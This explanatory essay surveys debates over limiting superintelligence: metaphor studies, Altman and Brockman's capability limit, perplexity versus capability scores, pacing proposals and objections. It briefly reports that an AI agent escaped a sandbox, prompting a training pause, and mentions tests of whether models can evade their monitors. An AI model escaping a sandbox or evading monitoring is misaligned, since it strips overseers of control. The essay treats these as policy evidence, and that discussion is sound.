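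All three positions rely on some limit to what people can know. They differ on whether anyone can prevent superintelligence and whether it would be good for people by default. The young Yudkowsky thought it would be ethical, so he saw little to plan for. Vinge doubted it would be ethical but thought nobody could prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that it would be fatal but that governments could prevent it.

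People who picture the singularity as an open frontier can argue for either haste or patience. If a vast future awaits, every year of delay wastes some of it. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom accepted this but still argued for caution. Galaxies will last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. His argument assumes that possible future people count as much as people alive now, which many philosophers reject.

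The idea of an intelligence explosion has led even the same person to opposite conclusions. Good came to suspect that the machine he had once thought necessary for human survival would lead to extinction. Two comments on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by AI company employees, differ in a similar but less extreme way. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that people must slow the race in order to survive. Will Yager of Anthropic also compared AI to splitting the atom, but gave the benefits as much weight as the risks. Chain reactions are used in both power stations and bombs, so the comparison only helps people who already know which of the two AI resembles.

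Altman changed his advice but kept much the same picture. In June 2025 he used the image of an event horizon to reassure people, and eighteen months later he was asking for limits. He had expected rapid progress all along, so the change seems to come from lower confidence that self-improving AI would go well for people.

### Can a metaphor change what people want?

These examples come from people who have thought about the subject for years. A metaphor might have more influence on someone new to the idea. The psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky tested this with a different subject in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). Participants read a short report about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. The report called crime either a beast or a virus, and was otherwise the same.

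In one experiment, 71 percent of those who read about crime described as a beast proposed stricter enforcement, such as more police, compared with 54 percent of those who read about crime described as a virus. The others mostly proposed social reforms. That 17-point gap was larger than the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the crime figures. In another experiment, the metaphor made no difference when it came at the end of the report, which suggests that it affects how people interpret the facts that follow it.

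Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers repeated the study in 2014 with four experiments and added a version without a metaphor. They found no difference between the beast and virus versions. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement whatever the wording. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinions about crime had shifted since their first study, and reported that the effect remained when their measure accounted for this. The effect may be real, but it is probably smaller and less dependable than the first results suggested.

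Metaphors can also affect how people judge an AI system. In a 2020 study by Pranav Khadpe and colleagues, 260 people worked with what they thought was an AI assistant. A human secretly played the part, without knowing which metaphor each participant had seen. People rated the assistant higher when the metaphor suggested low competence, such as a toddler, than when it suggested high competence. The metaphor had probably set their expectations, and low expectations are easier to exceed. An executive who promises the singularity might therefore attract attention now but disappoint people later.

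In a much larger study published in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI. They collected more than 12,000 over a year and sorted them into 20 main types, including tools and thieves. The metaphors and the attitudes behind them accounted for about 21 percent of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18 percent of the variation in their willingness to use it. Those are strong links for a survey, but they don't show that the metaphors shaped people's views, because someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief.

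None of these experiments used an event horizon or a frontier as a metaphor, so they are only indirect evidence about the singularity. In a direct test, several groups would read the same forecast about AI, each with a different metaphor except for a control group with none, and then say what governments should do. The test would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

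### A limit that moves with people

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that the aim of empowering people was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and thought every leading lab should make the same commitment.

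Constantin (2026) summarises the two principles of Altman and Brockman's proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a lab would have to show that it has enough safeguards. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

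On 6 December, Altman gave another reason for the limit. He wanted people to be able to "still understand and make good predictions about the future", and added that things people can't understand may be harder to control. He didn't think the limit had to be permanent, "because I think people will get smarter".

The proposal makes the most sense as an attempt to keep the prediction horizon ahead of us. Vinge thought human foresight would fail because of the gap between superhuman minds and ours, so limiting that gap should preserve some foresight. Vinge and Kurzweil treated reaching the horizon as inevitable, whereas Altman treats its position as a choice and expects people to push it back as they become more capable.

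Chess shows why the limit could loosen for either of the two reasons Altman and Brockman gave. A spectator who knows what the stronger player wants can predict the result. If the spectator doesn't know, a small rating gap at least gives the weaker player a reasonable chance of stopping the stronger one. Better safety methods would help people learn more about a machine's goals, and more capable people would narrow the gap in ability between themselves and the machine. Until either happens, a limit protects people against goals they don't know the machine has.

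Altman's confidence that people will get smarter is harder to justify. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas did improve, so AI can teach people something. But an education takes about twenty years, and nobody has a brain implant that raises intelligence. If human ability rises slowly, a limit tied to it must either last a long time or give way to competition. People could do much more with AI assistants, but they would then depend on the assistants to tell them what the stronger system was doing.

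It is also unclear which people the limit refers to. A limit relative to the average person would probably forbid systems that companies already sell. One relative to a whole research institute might allow many systems that nobody outside the institute could understand.

It is also not settled who would impose the limit. The November proposal was for labs to agree on one. Sanders reports that Altman wanted governments to impose it, while Stanciuc describes the idea as an agreement among labs.

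### How to measure the gap

Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had argued for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and gives each possible continuation a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, its loss is the average of −ln p over a long text, and its perplexity is e raised to the loss.

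A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 1/10 has a loss of 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, which is the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely options. It could store each piece in about 3.3 bits, since good prediction and good compression are mathematically equivalent. Pachocki argued that most of a modern AI's intelligence comes from this process, and that other techniques mostly make use of it. He published OpenAI's own scores, although they gave competitors a clearer idea of where the company stood.

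Perplexity is an awkward measure of how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse than even small language models at predicting the next piece of ordinary web text. By this measure, AI passed people years ago, when it could barely hold a conversation. Perplexity can be used to rank models against each other, but a limit set relative to people needs some other way to decide where on the scale the danger begins.

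People can't yet say what a given perplexity score means either. When Pachocki published the scores, Yudkowsky wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the remark and still thinks the measure is useful. This uncertainty is a serious problem for a limit meant to keep the future predictable, because a lab could know its next model's perplexity in advance without knowing what the model would be able to do.

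Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He praised the article and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

His first objection is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as mathematics and programming and gets rewards for doing well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capabilities.

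| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". This objection is damaging because a limit is meant to guarantee that no permitted model is too capable.

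OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. According to Mowshowitz, its pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have held back GPT-4.5 but allowed most of the progress of those years. The scores may have stayed flat partly because of a change in how the models split text, which can affect the score. Since GPT-5.3, however, pretraining has improved quickly again, so a limit on it would have more effect now than in 2024.

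Kaplan's second objection is that labs could easily cheat. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, explains that a lab could adjust its training to make the loss look worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost. Honest labs would also have trouble comparing scores, because each measures loss on its own text and in its own units. They could agree on a shared test text but would have to keep it out of their training data.

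The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's further warning that labs could use the time under a limit to find better training methods, and might then move ahead quickly once the limit loosened.

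Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used models that anyone can download to estimate how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did among the best downloadable models overall, with a likely range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true of the leading labs, a year's progress would take about 23 months under the limit, with a range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers so directly, since labs that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

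Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than this list of objections suggests. Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the labs, because only people inside a lab can examine models it has not released.

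These additions would make cheating much harder, but none of them directly measures people's ability to predict, which Altman said he wanted to protect. Labs could measure it by asking forecasters, before each new model is trained, what it will be able to do, and then scoring their answers. If the forecasts got steadily worse, the prediction horizon would be getting closer.

### A limit on speed

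Even with a limit on the gap, machines could reach that limit very suddenly, so some proposals limit how fast AI may improve. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that its signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signatories later rose to 1,171, including Pachocki and Kaplan.

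The statement combines all three pictures. It begins with "a dramatically better future", then warns that automated research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down yet, but they want the option to do so, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. This partly answers Vinge, who thought competition would defeat any ban, since an agreement has a better chance if each side can check that the others are keeping it.

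Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that labs must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He also rejected comparing AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how people build it.

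Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

If a leading model takes about three months to train today, a two-week wait adds at most about 15 percent to each cycle. The wait would have a much larger effect in an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's series from 1996 reached infinite speed because its doublings kept getting shorter. With a 14-day wait before each one, no doubling could take less than 14 days, so speed would never become infinite.

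A two-week wait between models would turn a finite-time singularity into exponential growth, but one doubling every two weeks would still multiply to a factor of 67 million in a year. A lab could also reduce the number of waits by making each new model a bigger improvement on the last. A fixed wait guarantees people some time to examine each model, and they would need to lengthen it if they couldn't finish in two weeks.

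Altman said that limits on "how fast and how far" self-improvement may go seemed more important to him than rules that let everybody use new models before labs apply them to automated research.

### Objections from both sides

Some critics think AI companies shouldn't be the ones to set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and a limit on everyone tends to help whoever is ahead. This is a good reason to let outsiders write and enforce the rules, though a company's motives don't show that its warning is false.

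Karpf also insisted that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, and that technologies develop in whatever direction makes money unless regulation changes the incentives. If he is right, saying that we have passed an event horizon does harm, because it makes a commercial choice sound like a law of physics. OpenAI's conduct supports him. The company says that in September, after an agent escaped a sandbox, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". A company that can pause hasn't passed a point of no return, although one brief pause doesn't show that all AI companies could stop together.

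Other people object to slowing down at all. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), wrote that any slowdown of AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called those deaths "a form of murder". His firm produces the podcast on which Altman argued for limits. Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" there and said he had found the need for limits hard to accept.

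People who want to slow AI development accept much of Andreessen's case. Amodei expects AI to make it possible to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The two sides therefore disagree about how much a delay would improve safety.

About 55 million people die each year, at the rate Yudkowsky used in 2000. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, and that a year's delay would postpone it by a full year. These assumptions favour haste as much as possible. Even so, by a rough calculation with 8.3 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

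Someone who puts the risk at one in a million should reject the delay, because it couldn't lower the risk enough to justify the wait. For someone who puts it at 10 percent, the delay is worthwhile if it removes about a fifteenth of the risk. But a delay could raise the risk if the most careful labs stopped for a year while less careful ones caught up.
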